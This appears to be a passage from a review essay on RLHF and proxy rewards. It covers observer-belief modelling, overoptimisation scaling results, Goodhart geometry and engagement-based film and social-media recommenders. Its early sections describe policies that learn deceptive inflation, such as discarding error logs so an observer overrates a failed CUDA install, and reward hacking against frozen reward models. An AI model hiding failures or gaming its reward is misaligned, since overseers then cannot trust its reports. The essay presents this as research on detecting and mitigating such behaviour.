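|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

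In the 50% case, RLHF selects the policy that discards errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better only if the observer were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, and few people are that suspicious of an assistant they use every day.

A more suspicious observer creates a different problem in the 10% case. The best choice is to stop, but stopping leaves a silent log, which the observer now reads as a probable cover-up. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will fail nine times in ten with its errors visible, because the observer prefers a visible failure to a silent log. This is called overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy. Discarding errors always looks better to the observer than stopping,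 because it produces either the same silent log or a visible success.

In the other example, the log leaves out successes instead of failures. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in it. A detailed log would show the success, but the observer finds it annoying and deducts 1 point. Compared with stopping after Python, installing NumPy successfully is worth 5 more points with the default log and 4 more with a detailed log, while a failed installation is worth 1 point less.

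With a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly, for an average gain of 2. But an observer who is 90% sure that silence means success will value stopping without trying the installation at 4.5, and the quiet attempt at only 1.75, because it may produce a visible error. RLHF therefore selects stopping, and the robot is rewarded for work it didn't do. If the observer is only 10% sure, they value stopping at 0.5, the quiet attempt at −0.25, and an attempt with a detailed log at 1.5, so RLHF selects the attempt with the log even though nobody wanted the log.

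### Can designers correct for the missing information?

Designers often know what observers can't see and could allow for it when interpreting feedback. If they know that an observer mistook the robot hand's feint for a grasp, they can treat the approval as evidence that the observer likes grasping. Lang and Forré use this example to argue that feedback should count towards the behaviour the observer believed had happened.

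Lang and colleagues tried this on the installation examples. They gave the learning software the observer's exact beliefs and fitted the rewards to the observer's choices with those beliefs taken into account. The results were:

| Test case | Best policy | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50%, suspicion 50% | Install, log errors | Install, discard errors | Install, discard errors |
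| CUDA works 10%, suspicion 90% | Stop | Install, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy works 50%, trust 90% | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy works 50%, trust 10% | Install quietly | Install with detailed log | Install quietly |

Modelling the observer produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF produced it in none. This is encouraging, but the test was small and its conditions favoured the method. The observer was a program whose beliefs were known because the researchers had set them, and the software had the observer's exact choice probabilities for every pair of runs. The experiment therefore tests the mathematics more than it provides evidence about people.

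The failure in the first row has a general explanation. A second theorem describes what unlimited comparisons can establish when the designer knows the observer's beliefs exactly. They determine the true returns up to an added constant, which makes no difference to the best policy, and up to a remainder that the authors call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that meets two conditions:

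- it leaves the apparent return of every possible view unchanged;
- it could come from changing the rewards of individual states.

If only one set of returns fits the observer's answers, the comparisons are enough to identify it. Otherwise, several sets fit equally well, and more data of the same kind can't show which is correct.

The CUDA installation has this problem because a success leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. Suppose the observer considers both cases equally likely, and the true reward is 10 in each. Rewards of −90 for success with normal logging and 110 for success with errors discarded also average 10, so the observer would give the same answers under either set of rewards. A policy trained on the false rewards would discard errors every time.

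The NumPy example does not have this problem. Its only ambiguous log could come from a run where the assistant stopped after Python or from one where NumPy installed quietly. We can work out the value of stopping from other runs, which the observer can identify with certainty. We can then use the answers about the ambiguous log to work out the value of the quiet installation.

By this reasoning, the second row should also have failed, because it has the same ambiguity as the first. Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the observer's answers lead to even worse policies than those produced by ignoring the problem and training on appearances.

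When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred returns, so designers don't need to know the beliefs perfectly. But they still need a good approximation, and beliefs differ from person to person. The theory also assumes that people form probabilities over every possible sequence of states, which they don't.

Lang and Forré try to make the idea more realistic. In their version, an observer judges a run by a set of features, such as "the object is in the hand", and has a belief about how strongly each is present. The ambiguity disappears if the observer's beliefs across all possible views are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They admit that nobody has a list of the features a real person uses, so they require only a model broad enough to represent the person's features and beliefs. They suggest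 adapting large pretrained models to do this, but have not tested the proposal in an experiment.

### An observer who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the observer knows the policy, understands how the environment works and updates beliefs perfectly. Such an observer could work out what the policy would achieve and give feedback that is correct on average without watching anything.

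In 100 attempts, a hand might feint 50 times and try to grasp the object the other 50 times, succeeding in 25 and visibly failing in 25. The observer sees 75 apparent grasps and knows that only a third are real, so gives each one a third of full credit. The total is 25, which is the number of real grasps. If the hand feinted every time, the same observer would give it no credit. More feints lower the credit for every apparent grasp, so feinting no longer increases the total.

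The authors call these conditions unrealistic. In RLHF the policy also changes throughout training, so an observer would have to keep track of it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that a person can form accurate probabilities about a changing assistant if they know its initial policy, the rule by which it changes and how the environment works. This holds even when the assistant limits what the person sees, although the person is then less certain about each case. People who judge clips have none of this knowledge, and they can't get it from the clips because feints and grasps look alike, so they would need an occasional look from another angle.

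Emmons and colleagues also show that an assistant that shares a person's goals completely may still have reason to limit what the person sees. For example, the person may make fewer mistakes when given fewer details. Discarding error messages is therefore not deceptive in itself. In the CUDA example, it is deceptive because the missing messages lead the observer to overrate the result.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a monitor that reads the full record of what an agent did. They don't model the observer's beliefs because, they argue, beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They also argue that capable agents can get around a fixed monitor, so they train theirs alongside the agent. The monitor is rewarded for exposing deception. A separate verifier checks its claims, and the agent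 is penalised for each one the verifier confirms.

If the penalty is large enough and the verifier reliable enough, deception no longer scores higher than an honest attempt. For the invented hand, an average penalty above 0.4 would make the feint score lower than the honest attempt. In tests with small language models, the method increased the number of tasks completed without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a shopping task, compared with the strongest alternative. The method depends on the record containing the missing evidence, which for the hand would mean data such as contact forces or joint positions as well as the video.

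## What goes wrong when a system optimises a prediction of approval?

A better camera or a monitor can correct an observer's mistakes, but the policy trains on the reward model's predictions, which can be wrong even when every human judgement the model learned from is right.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some policies learned only to avoid losing points in Pong, which led to endless rallies. This is a clear case because the comparisons were answered by a program with access to the game's score, so the observer had not been misled.

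The early clips probably caused this, because a policy that moves at random in Pong misses most balls and rarely wins a point. The comparisons therefore contained plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about scoring, so a policy that never missed would have earned close to the highest reward the model could give. More generally, as Christiano and colleagues explain, a policy gets into situations as it learns that its early behaviour rarely reached.

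### A good reward model, frozen

Reward models fail in the same way after much more training, so a shortage of early data can't fully explain the failure. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, and kept updating the reward model throughout. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

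New agents trained from scratch on a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still receiving feedback, although a finished model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The comparisons used to train each frozen model covered the behaviour of one agent, and a new agent could stumble on behaviour that they had never included.

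When feedback continued, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score dip while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. These dips were temporary because an annotator can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common. The team found persistent exploitation only when feedback had stopped. Their plots of the collapse show one run for each of the three games, so they are good evidence that it happens but weak evidence of how often.

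### How far can a policy move before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues measured this decline, which they call overoptimisation. It occurs when a proxy is optimised so far that performance on the goal starts to get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers from a language model. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

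They optimised the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to each prompt from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that score higher.

To say how much optimisation had taken place, they measured how far the new policy had moved from the original one, using a quantity called the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

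KL = average, over the new policy's answers, of log (probability under the new policy / probability under the original)

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy gives more of the answers that the original rarely gave. If a policy always gives an answer that the original gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues measure distance by its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, the best of 1,000 about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 only about 3.2.

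Two formulas fitted the gold scores, with the original policy's score set to zero:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce quality. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it successfully predicted results that hadn't been used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where it would make the improvement infinitely steep.

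Take the first formula with α = 1 and β = 0.1, so that the gold score is d(1 − 0.1d). Quality peaks at d = 5 and is back at its starting level at d = 10. The proxy's own score tends to go on rising roughly in proportion to d, so suppose here that it simply equals d:

| Distance d | Predicted score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
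| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

The answers are no better at d = 7.5 than at d = 2.5, and beyond d = 10 they are worse than before training. Someone who tracks only the predicted score, however, sees steady progress down the whole table.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so policies could move further before quality fell. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. That last result comes from only two policy sizes.

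The gold model stands in for human raters, but it scores an answer the same way every time, while people's ratings vary. It is also a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. If a policy finds a style of answer that both the proxy and the gold model overrate, both scores rise and the result looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues give these shared errors as one reason their results might not carry over to real raters. Real approval could therefore start to fall earlier than the gold score does. Even a perfect stand-in for the raters would measure only their approval, which is itself a proxy for the goal.

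### Why does quality rise before it falls?

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Imagine a person in a room who is supposed to get as far north as possible, but who earns one point for every metre north and one for every metre east. Walking north-east earns points fastest, and it also takes them north. Then they reach a wall that runs one metre south for every two metres east. Following the wall east earns two points for every one it loses, so the score keeps rising as the person moves south.

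A policy can be represented as a point in a space, according to how often it takes each action in each situation. The limits of what any policy can do form the boundaries of that space. The true reward and the proxy are two directions in it, and the angle between them measures how much they differ. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the boundaries, optimising the proxy always improves the true reward at first. Each time training reaches a boundary, it changes direction and may start to reduce the true reward.

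This also explains why a proxy can do harm even without noise. The points for going east were wrong from the beginning, but they did no harm while there was still room to go north as well.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, using proxies made by mixing the true reward with a random one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so decline is common but not inevitable. The figure isn't an estimate for RLHF, because none of the proxies came from human feedback.

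The geometry also gives a rule for stopping training in time. The proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks as training runs into more walls. Given an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal, training should stop once that gain falls below sin θ times its maximum. In the room, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71% of the maximum. Walking along the wall earns points at only 32% of the original rate, so training should stop at the wall.

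In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against a decline under every goal within the angle θ of the proxy. If the wall had run north and slightly west, the rule would still have stopped the walker there, although following the wall would have led further north. The rule also needs a reliable value of θ, because it no longer guarantees against a decline if the real angle is larger. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, but that estimate would limit the angle between the proxy and what experts approve of, which may not be the goal.

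### Rare answers with enormous errors

In practice, developers more often use a KL penalty, which subtracts a charge for moving away from the original policy:

training objective = average predicted reward − λ × KL

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to answers like those that people have judged. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely, depending on how common extreme errors are. If the error is light-tailed, like a bell curve, the probability of a very large error falls off at least exponentially. If it is heavy-tailed, the probability falls off more slowly, and a policy can exploit rare, enormous errors while barely increasing the KL divergence.

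For example, suppose the original policy produces an answer whose error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If training raises their frequency to one in 10,000, the average predicted reward rises by about 1.5, because these errors average 15,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.0017, because the policy behaves as before in 99.99% of cases. If the error is unrelated to quality, the answers are no better on average than before. With a normally distributed error of the same variance, the same rise would take a divergence of 1.5, several hundred times as much. A penalty on KL divergence would therefore discourage it much more strongly.

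Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets quality rise without limit. They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts.

Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails. An answer that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. Dependent errors can cause problems even if they don't favour bad answers on average. Suppose a model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly right but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. The highest scores will go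 almost entirely to middling answers that it overrates. A penalty on distance can slow the search for such answers, but it doesn't separate them from good ones.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but this is a problem when real outcomes are heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program's profits and losses. With a cap, the program would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

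### What more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of feedback affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use up, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

When the number of comparisons limits the gain, going from a thousand to a million of them doubles the logarithm but raises the gain by only about 41%. Comparisons help a policy pick out the best of the answers they cover, and the best score rises only slowly as more answers are added. The formula also implies that K, the allowance for optimisation, should grow in line with log M, since a smaller K wastes feedback and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

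The theory treats the qualities of different answers as independent, so judging one answer reveals nothing about a similar one. Real reward models are useful because they generalise between similar answers. The formula still explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. In these experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from it. The gold standard was again a model, so the formula describes how well training recovers that model's preferences.

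The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these as well. The paper used GPT-4's choices between answers in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the existence of the hump is better established than its exact shape. Correcting for answer length did not remove the hump. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before the first pass through the data is complete.

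Newer reward models write out a verdict, often with reasons, instead of producing only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) evaluates them by the policies they train, because a model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't show how well a policy trained on it will perform. The frozen Atari models, for example, fitted the behaviour they were trained on but failed on the behaviour of policies trained with their rewards.

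### What can the usual remedies repair?

The most direct remedy is fresh feedback on whatever the policy is currently doing. Gao and colleagues estimate its value by supposing that training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a score of about 1.8. Four rounds would peak at 7.2, four times as far from the original policy. This estimate is surely too optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The authors expect it to break down when the rounds become short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

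Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, like the three behind the backflip, can help detect problems between rounds. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one at 0.2, 2.2 and 3.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.8 to 1.0, but it loses 0.2 to 0.9 under a more pessimistic rule that uses each answer's lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation. However, this method depends on disagreement, and models that learn from the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. Ibarz and colleagues also found that using disagreement to choose which clips people should judge next worked no better than choosing at random, and it slowed training down.

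A KL penalty can have much the same effect as early stopping. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty just made training settle earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. With either method, developers need to know where to stop, and they can't learn this from the predicted score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system on human judgements not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

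All four remedies can bring predicted approval closer to actual approval, or keep the policy where the two are still close, but none of them brings approval closer to the goal. In the robot hand example, people making new comparisons from the same camera would still favour the feint. The members of an ensemble would make similar predictions because they would all have learned from the same approval. The feint would also score highly on human judgements held back for testing.

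A KL penalty or early stopping limits the damage because it limits all change. It would slow the learning of a real grasp as well as a fake one, and it wouldn't alter which of the two gets the higher reward. A team that stopped training when human ratings were highest would probably end up with the most convincing fake grasp.

Even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would not narrow the gap between approval and the goal. Developers would also have one less reason for caution, because further training would no longer lower approval, and the ratings would not show that progress toward the goal had stopped.

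## Which signs of approval do film recommenders use, and what do they miss?

The people who judged the robots watched clips to give feedback, but a film recommender gets most of its feedback from people who are just looking for something to watch. Its designers therefore have to decide which viewer actions count as approval.

Netflix has published a good deal about how it decides. Its engineers Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, treat recommending as a contextual bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each decision stands on its own. When a member opens the service, the policy takes in information about the visit and chooses which titles to show. Some of the member's responses come at once, such as skipping a title, playing it, giving it a thumbs-up or adding it to a list. Others come later, such as finishing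 a series or renewing the subscription. The engineers write a formula that combines responses into a reward for each recommended title, for example:

reward = f(play, complete, thumb)

The training software then uses records of past visits to find a policy with a higher expected reward. Before adopting it, the engineers run an A/B test, in which some members get the new policy, others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups.

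Pan and colleagues say they want members to have "lasting enjoyment". No server log records that, and they call their formula a proxy reward. The simplest version gives 1 point if the member plays the title and 0 otherwise. They warn that optimising too hard for plays can promote clickbait. For instance, a dull thriller with an exciting thumbnail could collect plays from people who turn it off after ten minutes.

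### The Netflix Prize

For much of its history, Netflix asked members to rate films from one to five stars. In 2006, it offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%, and a group of computer scientists won the money in 2009, as Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* recounts. The contest judged programs by how closely they predicted the stars that members had given. Its measure was the root-mean-square error:

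RMSE = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

A program that is off by one star on each of four films has an error of 1. A program that is exactly right about three of them and off by two stars on the fourth has the same error, because squaring makes large misses count for more.

This measure works well for a contest because anyone can check it and nobody has to agree on what makes a recommendation good. It is weaker as a guide to recommending. It counts errors on all rated films equally, although a service shows only a few titles at a time and mistakes about those matter most. It also covers only films that somebody chose to rate. A program could correctly predict that a member would give a documentary five stars after watching it, but be no help in predicting whether she would watch it.

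### One documentary and one comedy

Imagine that a service shows a documentary to 100 viewers and a comedy to 100 similar viewers. In the first group, 20 people watch the documentary, 15 finish it and 18 like it. In the second, 70 watch the comedy, 63 finish it and 42 like it. These invented figures give the following results:

| Measure | Documentary | Comedy | Better title |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who start it | 20 | 70 | Comedy |
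| Share of watchers who finish it | 75% | 90% | Comedy |
| People who like it | 18 | 42 | Comedy |
| Share of watchers who like it | 90% | 60% | Documentary |
| Likes minus dislikes | 16 | 14 | Documentary |

Each row defines a good recommendation differently. The service should show the comedy if a good recommendation is one that people take up, and the documentary if it is one that they rarely regret taking up. Finishing a film is a weaker sign of enjoyment than it looks, since at least 21 of the 63 people who finished the comedy didn't like it. They may have been watching with someone else or waiting for it to improve.

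In the last row, a disappointing evening counts against a film as much as a good evening counts for it. If it counted less than about 92% as much, the comedy would score higher. Viewing records don't contain this weight, so the designer has to choose it. A formula that counts likes and ignores dislikes in effect gives disappointing evenings a weight of zero.

The documentary's 90% also comes only from the 20 people who chose to watch it, who were probably keen on the subject. Suppose 24 of the other 80 would have liked it, and only 3 of the 30 people who skipped the comedy would have liked that. If everyone had watched both, 42 people would have liked the documentary and 45 the comedy, so the documentary's lead of 30 percentage points came entirely from who chose to watch. If a service responded to the 90% by promoting the documentary to everyone, it would draw in less interested viewers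 and the approval rate would fall.

Many people who watch a film never rate it. If half of those who like a film give it a thumbs-up, but only a tenth of those who dislike it give it a thumbs-down, the comedy gets 21 thumbs up and about 3 down. Its ratings are then 88% positive, although only 60% of its viewers liked it.

Another problem with counting plays is that many of the 70 people might have found the comedy without help. According to the economist Guy Aridor, whose research Kellogg Insight describes, the titles that really benefit from Netflix's recommendations are moderately popular ones with a strong niche. A recommender that earns a point for every play gets as much credit for a hit people were already looking for as for a film they would have missed.

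### Why did Netflix replace stars with thumbs?

Netflix replaced its five-star scale with thumbs in 2017. In its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, the company said the stars had confused members. Netflix used them to personalise suggestions, but many members assumed they went into a public average, as they do on shopping and review sites. The company said people understood a thumb as a way to teach the system their tastes. A thumbs-down also removed the title from the member's homepage, which gave members a reason of their own to use it. In place of the stars beside each title, Netflix displayed a "% Match", its prediction of how much that member would enjoy it.

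Ratings activity tripled when Netflix tested thumbs in place of stars. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that the test involved hundreds of thousands of users. A thumb holds less information than a star rating because it can't separate a favourite film from one that was merely fine. A rating out of five stars can carry up to 2.3 bits and a thumb up to 1 bit, so three thumbs in place of one star rating would be a modest gain at best. The larger gain may be in hearing from people who had never rated anything. Netflix's announcement gave no figure for whether members enjoyed the resulting recommendations more.

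Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports a further reason from Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice-president of product, who saw a big disconnect between how people rated titles and what they watched. Some members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often.

This mismatch could mean that the star ratings were misleading. Perhaps people rated films as critics would, and their viewing showed more accurately what they enjoyed. The viewing could instead have been misleading, if people who were tired after work put on whatever was easiest but were gladder afterwards to have seen a documentary. Or both records could be accurate, since a person can enjoy documentaries more but want one only once a month. The records alone can't show which explanation is right. Netflix didn't have to choose between them when it switched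 from stars to thumbs, because a thumb is also a stated opinion rather than a record of viewing.

### Choosing for tonight and choosing for later

Experiments on the timing of choices give some support to the idea that viewing can be a misleading sign of approval. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films. Some chose one film at a time, and others chose several at once and so would watch most of them later. The researchers predicted that people choosing several at once would pick more highbrow films, because a demanding film is more attractive when the effort is some way off. They also predicted more varied selections, because people tend to diversify when they make several choices together. The results confirmed both predictions, as did a second experiment with lottery tickets, in which the tempting option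 was a ticket that might win instantly.

The choices were real, which makes the result more persuasive than a questionnaire's would be. But choosing several films at once changes both the delay and the wish for variety, so it is hard to say how much of the taste for highbrow films comes from delay alone. Read and colleagues also left open which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

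*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) looked for the same pattern among paying customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers on its most popular plan kept an ordered list of films they wanted, and could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked without late fees. When a customer returned a disc, the company posted the next available film on the list. The order of the list therefore recorded what people wanted to watch in future, while the order in which they returned discs roughly recorded what they felt like watching once the films were at home.

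The researchers needed to score how far each film was a "should" film, with mainly long-term value, or a "want" film, with mainly short-term appeal. They paid 145 American volunteers to rate films on both scales. They then used the ratings for 500 of the films to fit a formula based on features such as genre and age, and applied it to all 17,258 titles in the Quickflix database. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, was at the "should" end, and *Alien vs. Predator* was close to the "want" end.

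Over four months in 2006, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 discs and kept each for 12 days on average. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation increase in its "should" score. The predicted difference between *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator* was 17%, or a day and a half. The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3% of pairs where the first had the higher "should" score, and in 11.3% of pairs where the second had the higher score.

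These effects are small. Only 55% of customers kept "should" films longer, where chance alone would give about half. Rough measurement may hide part of the effect. The formula explained only 44% of the variation in the volunteers' average scores, and some customers must have watched the first disc before the second arrived. Highbrow films were slightly less popular, which counts against another explanation Milkman and colleagues considered, that people liked these films more and kept them longer to watch again. The delay shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which suggests that they had not been putting these films off for a good reason.

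For a modern recommender, the finding means that people add films to a list and start films under different conditions, so the two actions aren't strong and weak versions of the same signal. A service that trains only on what people start will learn mostly from their choices for that same night.

### How can more viewing mean less satisfaction?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this conflict mathematically. They compare a streaming or social media service to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest would like more, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. In the model, the service aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

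A person in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as an episode of a series, the impulsive side may carry the person straight into the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to go on. The reflective side also decides whether to open the service in the first place, and it takes into account that the impulsive side may keep the session going too long. Four numbers describe the situation:

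- v is the average value of an episode to the reflective side, as long as it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each episode, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that the impulsive side carries the person into another episode. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The session has two parts. While the reflective side wants to watch, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) episodes on average, each episode brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the impulsive side prolongs the session by an average of p/(1 − p) episodes, and each of these costs W because the person gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding up the two parts gives:

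satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

episodes watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If satisfaction would be below zero, the person doesn't open the service at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results for different levels of moreishness are:

| Moreishness p | Episodes watched | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
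| 0.9 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

If a service made its programmes steadily harder to stop watching, viewing would double, which would look like success, and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

They could also be a real success. If p stays at 0 and better programmes raise q from 0.8 to 0.875, the person again watches 8 episodes, but satisfaction rises to 8 instead of falling to 2. Average session length is the same in both cases, so a service that measures only that can't tell them apart.

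In this model, moreishness isn't bad in itself. Suppose programmes that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p. Satisfaction then rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls. Viewing keeps rising until p is about 0.9, when the person watches more than 14 episodes in a session and gains nothing overall.

Engagement can mislead even when people feel no impulse to keep watching. Stretching a good story over more episodes can raise q while lowering v. With p = 0, changing q from 0.8 to 0.9 and v from 2 to 1.3 doubles the session from 5 episodes to 10 but cuts satisfaction from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the material that maximises engagement differs from the material that maximises satisfaction, the engagement-maximising material is either more moreish or, as in this example, holds people's interest for longer while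 giving them less value per item. They also prove that if nothing on the service is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement gives people close to the best available satisfaction.

All of this is theory and doesn't measure how moreish any real service is. It fits a series whose next episode starts automatically better than it fits a single film, which gives viewers fewer chances to continue on impulse. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a judgement about whose view should count and can't be established mathematically.

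### What people say about posts chosen for engagement

The largest direct comparison here between engagement and stated preferences comes from social media rather than film. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent on a post. For each participant, they collected the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

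Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices higher, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. So the ranking that kept people on the site longer also showed them political posts they were less likely to want.

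The small positive result for tweets overall suggests that engagement has some connection to what people want. The two diverged clearly only for political posts, which often provoke a reaction that people would rather not have had. The size of the effect can't be applied to films, which differ from tweets in length and in how people choose them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they were filling in a survey rather than scrolling.

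Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that participant had rated. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side, which is a problem of its own. They showed less hostility towards the participant's own side but about as much towards the opposing side. The pool was very small, and Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of it, so a wider choice of tweets might have given a better result.

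### Do surveys and retention close the gap?

Companies that run recommenders know that clicks and viewing time can mislead. They usually say they check these against slower, more considered signals, above all whether people keep using the service. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes A/B tests aimed at improving member retention and medium-term engagement. In a talk about this work, Basilico, an engineer who co-wrote the 2024 post, explains that members who find films they enjoy get more value from the service and stay subscribed, and their subscriptions pay for more films.

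The model of Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this reply. In the model, a person's reflective side decides whether to come back, even though the impulsive side prolongs each session. Cancelling a subscription is likewise more deliberate than letting the next episode play. In the table above, the service would see the problem in its retention figures at the last step, when the person leaves.

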